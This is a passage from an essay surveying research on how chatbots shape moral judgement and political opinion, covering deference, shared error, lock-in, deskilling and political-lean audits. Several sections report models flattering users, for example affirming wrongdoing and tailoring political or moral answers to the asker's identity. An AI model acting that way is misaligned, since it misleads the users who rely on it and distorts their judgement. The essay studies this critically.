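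Several of the critics Hills discusses think this asks too much. Jones describes a man who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and argues that he ought to believe the women who point it out. Markovits compares moral advice with medical advice: a patient has a good reason to take a drug her doctor recommends, even if she can't explain how it works. Sliwa argues that deference seems odd largely because philosophers' examples feature people who ask what every adult should know, such as whether killing the innocent is wrong. On Sliwa's view, their ignorance is disturbing, but asking is a sensible way to remedy it. A blog post, *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that testimony gives people knowledge without understanding, but argues that something can be less than ideal without being bad.

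Hills concedes much of this, including that people with poor moral judgement may do best to find a good adviser and follow the advice. The remaining claim is modest but plausible: deference leaves out something valuable, so a person who could work the question out with reasonable effort has some reason to do so.

How far the claim applies to chatbots depends on what people ask them. Howell sees little wrong with deferring to someone's knowledge of the facts, such as whether a certain animal can feel pain. Howell finds it somewhat more troubling to ask an adviser what follows from one's own values, and most troubling to ask which values to hold. Chatbots also usually give reasons, and Hills doesn't object to advice that the listener assesses critically. The concern is that people may accept the verdict without considering the reasons, and the evidence on how often they do is mixed. *ChatGPT's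 advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice influenced people's judgments whether or not it gave reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026), however, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. Both findings could be true if people will accept advice without a reason but notice when the reason given is bad.

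### Mistakes that nobody can check

Bad moral advice from a chatbot can be harder to detect than a factual error. A traveller who is given the wrong train time finds out at the station, but she may never find out that she was given bad advice about what she owes her father. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of track records. People can check whether an adviser has been right about moral questions only if they already know the answers, in which case they hardly need the adviser.

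Howell thinks people exaggerate the problem, because we can test an adviser on questions we are sure about and then trust the advice on others. We can also take other people's word that an adviser is good, which is how most of us come to trust physicists, whose track records we couldn't check either. Hills adds that general doubts about moral reliability apply just as much to our own judgement, so they are no reason to prefer it to an adviser's.

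These replies are good, but they work less well for chatbots than for people. Trusting an adviser on hard questions because it did well on easy ones assumes that the adviser brings the same judgement to both. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that. The models' verdicts about who was to blame often changed when the researchers retold everyday dilemmas from another point of view, or varied whether the model gave its explanation before or after its verdict, although the moral evidence was the same. The changes were concentrated in borderline cases, so a model could pass every test a user thought of and still be unreliable on the questions she wanted help with.

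High ratings for a model's moral advice don't remove the need to check it. According to earlier research that *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, people can find a model's moral advice as good as a professional ethicist's, or better. The same summary reports that models adapt their moral justifications to who seems to be asking, which might well improve their ratings.

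Still, people can detect some moral errors without agreeing on a moral theory. If a model blames the husband when he describes a quarrel and the wife when she describes the same quarrel, at least one verdict is mistaken. Researchers who put the question both ways will catch the error. A user who asks only once won't, although asking again from the other side would take her a minute. Moral advice also usually rests on factual claims, which people can check.

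### One adviser for millions

Suppose that 1,000 people want to know how generous a benefit should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and that a right answer exists. Each consults a different adviser, and the advisers' errors are independent, average zero, and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The errors largely cancel out, so the average of the 1,000 answers typically misses by 5 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.16 points. If all 1,000 people instead consult one model that is wrong by 5 points, the average is also wrong by 5 points, and asking more people doesn't reduce the error.

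Relying on AI can make a group's judgment worse without any one user noticing a loss. If the model is off by only 3 points, a typical user gets a more accurate answer by adopting the model's. But when everyone does so, their individual errors no longer cancel out, and the average answer goes from nearly right to 3 points off. A referendum among them would then give a worse result, even though each person had a good reason to switch.

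However, the figure of 0.16 assumes that human advisers' errors are independent, which is unlikely when they read the same newspapers and grew up in the same society. If any two advisers' errors correlate at 0.2, the average typically misses by 5 × √(0.2 + 0.8/1,000), or about 2.2 points, which is about as accurate as the average of five independent advisers. Whole societies have accepted slavery, and polling more of their members would not have corrected the mistake. People therefore already share some errors, and relying on AI would make errors more widely shared, by an amount that could be large or small.

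When people disagree because they value different things, there may be no single right answer for the errors to centre on. The loss from relying on AI would then be a loss of variety, with fewer people holding unpopular views that later prove to have some merit.

Models that adapt to their users would make the errors less uniform, but they might also leave users less room to develop. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites this concern from Leuenberger, who worries that a personalised adviser extrapolates cautiously from what the user already believes. Leuenberger would prefer a general adviser that exposes everyone to competing views.

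### Opinions that come back through the model

Companies train their models partly on what people write and on which replies they prefer. If models also influence what people think, later models could learn from opinions that earlier models helped shape. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this feedback loop could entrench existing beliefs until the alternatives have almost disappeared, a state they call lock-in.

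Their mathematical model has *N* agents, one AI and its users, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each user makes a new, imprecise observation, then combines her own evidence with the AI's latest estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. The AI forms its estimate by combining the users' estimates in the same way. λ₁ measures how much the AI trusts each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ measures how much each user trusts the AI's. A value of 1 means taking the confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth of its stated value.

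Users mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, when part of what it tells them is their own earlier opinion. They count the same evidence twice and become more confident, and the AI then learns from their confidence. Each time confidence passes from the users to the AI and back, it is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 1 or less, new evidence eventually outweighs the repeated opinions and everyone arrives at the truth. If it is above 1, the repeated confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group's early beliefs outweigh everything it learns later. With 100 users and both trust values (λ₁ and λ₂) at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. With both at 0.2, it is 4, and the group is certain to settle on a false answer.

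For a chatbot with 100 million users, trust values just above 0.0001 would meet the condition if the AI gives each additional user as much weight as the last. If it instead gives all its users together a fixed weight *c*, however many there are, then λ₁ is *c*/(*N* − 1), the product becomes *c*λ₂, and the number of users drops out. Qiu and colleagues accept that people discount opinions as a group grows, but the result depends on how training weighs the AI's users, which the theorem does not specify. The mathematical model also leaves out conversations between users, fact-checking, and anything an AI can work out independently of human opinion.

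Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model playing citizens and another copy playing the authority they consulted. On four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the citizens' views ended up clustered near one end of the scale. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but is poor evidence about people, because copies of one model are likely to converge when they are told to trust an authority that repeats their own views.

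Their third source is WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when all are unrelated. Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend also bent downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. But among the most active 1% of users, with other differences held constant, the drop on the main measure was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), though it was significant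 on two of the six measures.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, which seems right, since a new version may attract different users or suit different tasks. More importantly, the data show which subjects people type about, not which side they take. People could discuss fewer moral topics and still disagree about them as much as before. Lock-in is still a coherent possibility with a clear mechanism, and the data so far neither establish it nor rule it out.

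### Judgement that goes unused

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that moral judgement is a skill that people acquire through practice and could lose if machines took that practice away. Vallor called this moral deskilling. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) warn of "cognitive surrender", or handing authority over one's beliefs to an automated system without reflecting on it. They argue that earlier tools took over particular tasks such as remembering and calculating, whereas a chatbot can search for the evidence, weigh it and recommend a conclusion, which leaves the user little to practise on.

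People have lost skills to technology before without much harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on that judgement. Moral judgement is clearly one of these skills, but whether chatbots erode it is a separate question.

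In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) found 584 empirical papers reporting or investigating such effects, only 21 of which concerned AI. Those 21 mostly dealt with critical thinking and creativity in students and other adults, and relied heavily on self-reports. The researchers deliberately searched for harms, so their collection can't show the balance of harm and benefit. They note that earlier fears of widespread "digital dementia" turned out to be vastly overstated.

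A proper test would randomly assign people to spend some months either taking their moral questions to a chatbot or managing without one, and then give everyone new dilemmas to handle unaided. Their answers could reasonably be scored on Hills's list of abilities, particularly the ability to apply a reason from one case to a similar one. Until someone runs such a study, moral deskilling is a sensible conjecture supported mainly by analogy with other skills.

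### How often people hand over moral judgement

These dangers matter little if people seldom rely on chatbots for moral judgement. The best evidence on how often they do comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service, all from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger model rated the rest. The researchers worked from ratings and summaries without reading the conversations.

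The researchers regard a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment rather than whether it had occurred. The category "value judgment distortion potential" covers conversations in which a user delegates moral judgements to the AI. Anthropic gives the frequencies in its summary of the study.

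| Rating | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person") | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgement ("I only trust your ethical guidance") | 1 in 2,100 |

There were 7,883 moderate or severe cases, about 1 in 190 conversations. Most often, the AI judged the character of someone in the user's life, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them. Some asked about public figures and institutions instead. About 5% of conversations on society and culture had moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 8% of those on relationships and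 lifestyle and under 1% of those on software.

The ratings are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of them fell within one level of a human rater's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass on all but the severe cases. The scale also measures who makes a judgement, not how good the judgement is. A woman who describes being beaten and asks whether it is abuse should get a plain yes, but a string of such answers could count towards the same rating as flattering verdicts on a one-sided story. The scale reflects the researchers' view that people must discover their values for themselves, which is attractive but, as Jones's example shows, isn't always the best policy.

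The researchers detected no case in the 1.5 million conversations in which someone had adopted a value judgement that was not her own. But their method could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, so it would miss anyone whose values had shifted without her noticing. Records of single conversations also cannot show whether someone returns every day for moral instruction, or whom she would have asked otherwise, such as a friend who might also have called her partner toxic.

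Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. In this sample, conversations with moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether people came to rely on Claude more or whether different people began leaving ratings. Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average.

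Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) found that people asked for guidance on what to do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations. Three-quarters of these requests were about health, careers, relationships or money. The remaining quarter included requests mainly about ethics, along with those about parenting, law, spirituality and personal development, although many questions about relationships are surely moral ones too. About 22% of those asking mentioned that they had also turned to other sources of support.

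*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. The advice had a lot of influence, but the people who followed it weren't necessarily deferring to GPT-4o. By Howell's definition, someone who acts on advice because they see the point of it isn't deferring. Anthropic (2026) reports a Stanford team's finding that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations with Claude and usually adapted what it produced. But those conversations covered all kinds of work, and people may well be more careful with a legal letter than with a judgement about a family member.

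### Older advisers, and the faults of human reflection

Nobody works out their values from scratch, since children have to take moral views on trust, as Howell points out, and adults keep absorbing them from friends, novels, teachers and religious leaders. So if relying on a chatbot weakens moral reflection, relying on a priest should too. This seems largely correct as a reply to the claims about understanding and unchecked mistakes. Howell's own examples of deference include people who consult priests, and a parishioner who never asks why is no better off than a chatbot user who does the same.

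The reply is weaker against the claims about shared error and feedback. A town's parents, teachers and clergy contradict one another, so someone raised on one set of views will usually run into another. But the same few models serve people in thousands of towns, and a user who compares two of them may be comparing models trained on much the same text. A chatbot is also available at any hour, for as long as the user wants to talk, so it could displace other advisers in a way that no single book has. Stanford University (2026) quotes the researcher Cheng, who worries that flattering advice makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, when some friction is good for relationships.

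Defenders of AI advice also point out that unaided reflection is often bad. People favour their own interests, overlook relevant facts, and judge the same conduct differently in a friend and a rival. In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" to help with this. The user would tell it her moral principles, and it would gather the relevant facts and work out which option best fitted those principles, without fatigue or self-interest. A shopper who wants to avoid clothes made in dangerous factories can't investigate every supplier, but the advisor might be able to.

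In Howell's terms, the user of such an adviser defers to it about facts and about what her own values imply, but chooses the values herself. This avoids the most troubling kind of deference. However, people seldom have a finished list of principles to enter. They often discover what they value by struggling with a case, and may revise a principle when they see where it leads. An adviser that applies the principles they entered earlier could deprive them of the chance to make those revisions.

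### Chatbots that ask questions

Partly for this reason, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates questions people until they see the problems in their own opinions. Lara and Deckers's assistant would ask the user for her reasons, supply relevant facts, and point out unclear concepts and gaps in logic, but leave the conclusion to her. If it worked, she would be practising the abilities on Hills's list.

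Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, makes a broader case for the same approach. Koralus argues that modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle. If they refuse AI help, they may lose their agency, meaning their ability to act effectively, but if they let AI frame their choices, they may lose their autonomy, because the priorities that guide their lives no longer come from them. Koralus compares the second danger to "nudging", which means steering people through defaults and wording while leaving all the options open. A government that nudges people into a pension scheme affects one decision, whereas an AI that nudged them in every part of life would be "autocomplete for life". It would also interfere with how societies learn, which Koralus thinks depends on many people inquiring separately. Koralus proposes AI that keeps complexity manageable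 and asks good questions, so that people still form their own judgements.

To rebut the claim that nudges are unavoidable, Koralus cites research suggesting that framing effects are hard to find, including an analysis in which the evidence for nudging disappeared after correction for publication bias. But if nudges are that weak, nudging by AI is also less of a threat. Koralus could answer that a system in constant conversation with its user has many more ways to influence them than a pension form does. The persuasion experiments support that answer, although they tested open argument and not subtle framing.

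A chatbot can also influence people through the questions it asks. If it asks a voter how rent control affects the supply of housing, but never how eviction affects a family, it has influenced her without giving any advice. The Socratic design reduces deference, but somebody still has to decide what the chatbot asks about.

CONSIDER, a prototype chatbot by Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, openly presents a coherent case against the user's view. They built it for what they call radical moral disagreements, on subjects such as abortion, where opinions are tied to people's identities and there may be no principled middle ground. Its design follows John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons for taking opposing views seriously: the other side may be right, it may hold part of the truth, and even if it is wrong, answering it helps people understand their own position. The chatbot is meant to help users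 understand their own values better, whether or not they change their minds. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues don't count a move towards the middle of an opinion scale as success, because users may do so out of tiredness or deference to a confident-sounding chatbot.

Supporters of practicing moral disagreement with chatbots hope that people will explore hostile views more readily when no one is there to think worse of them. That seems likely, but the absence of another person is also a limitation. Much of the difficulty of moral disagreement is facing someone who is hurt or angry, and practice with a chatbot may not prepare people for that.

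There is little evidence that any of these designs improves moral reflection. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe CONSIDER's design and risks but report no trial of its effects, and Koralus's paper is a philosophical argument. The closest experiments tested the "street epistemologist" and Argyle and colleagues' interviewing chatbot. They show that a questioning chatbot can affect what people think, but not that people reasoned better afterwards or could explain their views to someone who rejects them.

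Such chatbots may also struggle to find users. People who hand over moral judgement to Claude usually ask for a verdict, and they seem to like getting one. Ordinary training may do little to counter this. In training, companies use preference models, programs that predict which replies people will favour. Sharma and colleagues used one to choose among Claude's answers to 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

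## Whether chatbots move opinions when nobody has told them to persuade

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a wealth tax is fair is usually talking to a model that hasn't been told to change her mind. Most of the large effects in the experiments came from models that had been told to persuade, so those results are a poor guide to her case. Her opinion might still change because the model's answers lean towards one political side, agree with whatever she already thinks, or draw on slanted sources. There is good evidence that models lean politically and agree with their users, but much less that this changes anyone's opinion.

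### How researchers measure a political lean

The usual method is to give the model a political questionnaire written for people and score its answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three of these to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The longest had 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question, they compared the model's answers with those of Democrats and of Republicans using the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set into the other. All six models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divided the parties most.

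Törnberg and Schimmel then put "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" in front of the 500 most partisan questions, and the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. With "progressive Democrat" instead, it rose to 85–93%. They suspect that models treat a bare multiple-choice question as coming from a researcher or pollster and give the answer such a person would probably want. When they asked the models what the unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican one 11%.

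According to the paper, the models moved eight times as far to the right as to the left. That ratio compares average distances, and counting questions instead gives a ratio closer to three or four. A model that starts at 75% also has little room to go up. The wording may also have prompted role-play, since a model could take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer as a conservative Republican. Even so, a questionnaire score is clearly a bad guide to what a model will tell a Republican who has mentioned her politics.

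Questionnaires also differ greatly from ordinary use. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier audits in which the measured political lean varied with the topic, the wording of the prompt, and the model's size and origin. Newer tests score longer answers. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) found that four well-known models opened with a libertarian or left-wing argument in 52% to 68% of replies, depending on the model and on whether the issue was social or economic. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models played out political scenarios, and seven scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that this could be chance. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis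 in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments and Gemini gave both left- and right-leaning ones.

So most models lean left, Grok is near the centre or inconsistent, and the size of the lean depends on who is measuring. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 people rate models' answers to 200 questions taken from Reddit posts on 20 disputed American issues, such as abortion and gun control. Participants stated their own position on an issue, then read one answer without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

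| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the reader's own side | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Conservatives approved of the two-sided answers about as much as liberals did, which suggests that they don't simply like AI less. Approval of these answers was only about 0.06 lower than approval of answers that took the reader's side, although on abortion conservatives' approval dropped by 26%. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." Grok's overall result was balanced partly because it leaned left on some issues, such as abortion, and right on others, such as deportation.

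People can like an answer without being influenced by it, since it may just repeat what they already believe.

### Whether a lean changes anyone's opinion

In an early study from 2024, Potter and colleagues reported that American voters moved towards the Democratic presidential candidate after discussing the candidates with models that had not been told to persuade them. Those models are now long out of date, and later researchers have mostly studied models that they themselves set up to lean one way.

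Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three ran on GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model. The researchers created the slant by adding hidden text before each message, including instructions on how to treat the particular topic. They told participants nothing about bias.

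In the first task, people rated their opinions on two obscure subjects before and after learning about them. One was a subject liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, an American law against wildlife trafficking, and the other was one conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. On the liberal subjects, the conservative chatbot moved both parties to the right compared with the neutral one, multiplying the odds of a larger rightward change by about four (the coefficients were 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans). On the conservative subjects, the liberal chatbot roughly halved those odds in both parties, and the conservative one raised them clearly only among Democrats.

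In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the chatbot their first budget, discussed its comments and submitted a final version. Democrats with the conservative chatbot took 8.4% of the budget away from education and welfare, and Republicans with the liberal chatbot added 8.4% to them. These figures are measured from each person's first budget, so they include any changes people would also have made with a neutral chatbot.

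About half of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and their opinions shifted as much as those of people who didn't. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which a warning reduced persuasion. But the people who noticed the slant may have done so because their chatbot was pushing harder, and the sample was small for this comparison.

Fisher and colleagues deliberately built the slant into their chatbots, so their main result shows what an operator could do with one. Their neutral chatbot is more relevant here. On the liberal subjects, it moved participants from both parties so far left that the liberal chatbot had no further effect. Fisher and colleagues suggest this is because people have no party line to follow on such subjects. Wildlife protection may also sound good to people once someone explains it. About 81% of participants opened by asking what the subject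 was, and no group read a plain encyclopedia entry for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from a lean in the neutral chatbot and how much came from learning what the Lacey Act does.

Ordinary models have done little to change opinions on familiar issues. Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect when models discussed policy without steering. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that in sycophancy experiments by Rathje and colleagues, an unprompted version of GPT that discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare also had no effect on political attitudes. One would expect this from the research on campaigns. If the models' ordinary left lean affects opinions at all, it probably does so on subjects people have never thought about.

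A chatbot's political lean can also change while people are using it. In 2024, a team at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models nearly every day. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time, and that the models were sensitive to steering. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* found that, of seven chatbots, only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington.

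Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025, described earlier, show that one edit to a system prompt can put a political claim in front of many people overnight. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of them came to believe it, and those who had asked about something unrelated, such as baseball, may well have just been puzzled.

### Why agreement would not show up in an average

A chatbot that leans one way pushes everyone in that direction, while a sycophantic one pushes people apart by agreeing with what each of them already believes. Most of the studies above report an average change, which can hide the effect of sycophancy because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

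Suppose half of a sample are conservatives who average 30 on a 100-point scale, where 100 is the most liberal answer, and the other half are liberals who average 70. A left-leaning chatbot moves everyone up by 3 points. An agreeable chatbot moves the conservatives down by 3 points and the liberals up by 3.

| Chatbot | Conservatives | Liberals | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
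| Leans left | 33 | 73 | 53 | 40 |
| Agrees with the user | 27 | 73 | 50 | 46 |
| Leans left and agrees with the user | 30 | 76 | 53 | 46 |

The agreeable chatbot widened the gap between liberals and conservatives by 6 points but left the average unchanged, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that it had no effect. If the chatbot both leaned left and agreed with users, all of the change would come from liberals, but the researcher would see the average shift 3 points to the left and might suppose that conservatives were being won over. In a sample that is 70% liberal, agreement alone moves the average 1.2 points to the left, which could be mistaken for a small lean in the chatbot.

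The last row may describe the realistic case. In Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, a stated Republican identity more than cancelled the left lean, while a stated Democratic identity added to it. To find out how a model that responds this way affects opinion, researchers have to report results separately for people who started on different sides, or measure how far people are from the middle.

### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

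Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how extreme people's attitudes were in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Across three experiments, 3,285 Americans had short conversations about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), some participants in the first two experiments talked with an unprompted model, some with a model told to affirm their views, and some with a model told to question their views and encourage openness to other perspectives. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

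The affirming chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, and the questioning chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the affirming chatbot and chose it when they could. They also thought it was unbiased and the questioning one was highly biased. The warnings that weakened persuasion in other experiments worked by making people wary, but hardly anyone is wary of a source that agrees with them, so suspicion may not protect people from an affirming chatbot.

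The third experiment separated flattery from information. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the person's view, and others only validated it or disagreed with it. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment of the chats. So what people like about sycophancy doesn't seem to be what changes their minds, which fits the finding from the persuasion experiments that information accounts for much of chatbots' persuasive effect.

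Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* how this could happen even to a careful reasoner. A person who asks for evidence on gun control may treat the facts in the reply as a fair sample. If the model selected them because they fit the view she had expressed, she learns almost nothing new from them, yet each one makes her more confident without bringing her closer to the truth.

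Something similar happens in personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, described in the paper's 2025 preprint, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either took their side or didn't. A single conversation with the sycophantic model made people less willing to accept responsibility and repair the relationship. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the largest reduction was 28%, and a more machine-like tone made no difference. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy (Tech Policy Press, *What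 research says about AI sycophancy*).

Both teams told at least some of their models how agreeable to be. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic model endorsed people's behaviour about as often as commercial models do, which makes it a fair stand-in for them. But they compared it with a model altered to be less agreeable, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more willing to apologise if they hadn't talked to an AI.

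### When an agreeable chatbot brings people together

Conlon and Schwardmann made that comparison, and the result surprised nearly everyone they had asked to predict it. Each of their 1,510 American participants faced 10 of 30 decisions from economics and related fields. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others were matters of judgement, such as how much of a winner's prize to give to the loser, or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away, chatted for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2), or chatted with one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

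The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than without a chat. The two groups started about 1.03 SD apart, so the conversation closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Of 249 researchers who had made predictions about the effect, 82% expected the gap to widen.

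This seems to be because 38% of the considerations still went against the person's leaning, and some of these were new to the person. On questions with a correct answer, people became more accurate. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts. The extra-sycophantic version, in which 77% of the considerations supported the person's leaning, left the gap about as wide as it would have been with no chat. So sycophancy does push people apart, but in this experiment the information from an ordinary chatbot more than offset this effect.

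These results are mostly consistent with those of Rathje and colleagues. In their experiments, the chatbot that made people more extreme had been instructed to affirm their views, and the unprompted one did not move political attitudes. The remaining difference is that the strongly agreeable chatbot widened divisions over gun control but not over tax bills and prize money. This may be because most of the 30 decisions were not partisan, and few people have long-held views about how to divide a prize.

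The two teams also reported different user preferences, but they made different comparisons. Rathje and colleagues found that people prefer an agreeable chatbot to one that challenges them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated an extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful than one that was already agreeable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. People may like about as much agreement as they now get. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, and the researchers found no trend since 2024.

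### Writing with an AI assistant

People also encounter a model's opinions when it finishes their sentences. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people use a writing assistant that favoured one side to write about whether social media is good for society. Their texts, and the opinions they gave afterwards, leaned towards the assistant's side.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how this happens, using logs from 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant that made suggestions at the cursor. Writers stopped searching their memories for something to say and began reacting to the suggestions, accepting them or building on them. If that is right, the assistant can influence writers just by suggesting an idea before they have thought of their own, without having to win an argument.

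AI writing assistance may also affect readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies how AI help changes what readers think a writer believes. A slanted assistant could therefore give people a false picture of public opinion even if no writer's own views changed.

### Election answers and their sources

Even a chatbot that is politically neutral and doesn't flatter its users can mislead them if it relies on poor sources. Several organisations checked for this before the 2026 midterms, and their findings differ widely.

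The harshest assessment came from Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of the election answers failed only on bias or sources. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, written by one of Forum AI's experts, lists some of the flaws that counted, including a clear partisan lean and a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet.

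NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines, which many people would otherwise use. The chatbots failed less often, and their answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates to search results. Without such a comparison, a failure rate of 90% doesn't show that voters are worse off for asking a chatbot.

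States United, an American group, looked at nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six closely contested states. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39% of its answers and Google's AI in 56%. Wikipedia was the main source on candidates. Relying on it doesn't amount to propaganda, but it is a weakness, particularly for local candidates with thin Wikipedia pages.

According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Danish researchers tested leading chatbots as political advisers in February and March 2026 and concluded that people should not use them for this, partly because users can hardly assess the information critically. However, someone who asks how to vote has often just explained her politics, so the answer may follow her views more than the model's default lean. That helps a voter who knows what she wants and needs to find the candidate who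 offers it, but it could lead one who is still making up her mind to decide too early.

These organisations examined chatbots' answers but did not measure voters' opinions. To find out whether sources affect opinions, researchers would have to randomly vary which outlets a chatbot draws on and then ask people what they think.

### Repeated use and models that remember

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, while many people talk every day with one that stores information about them. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. For one group, the model kept summaries of earlier conversations. For another, it had a profile from a long questionnaire, and for a third, it had no information about them.

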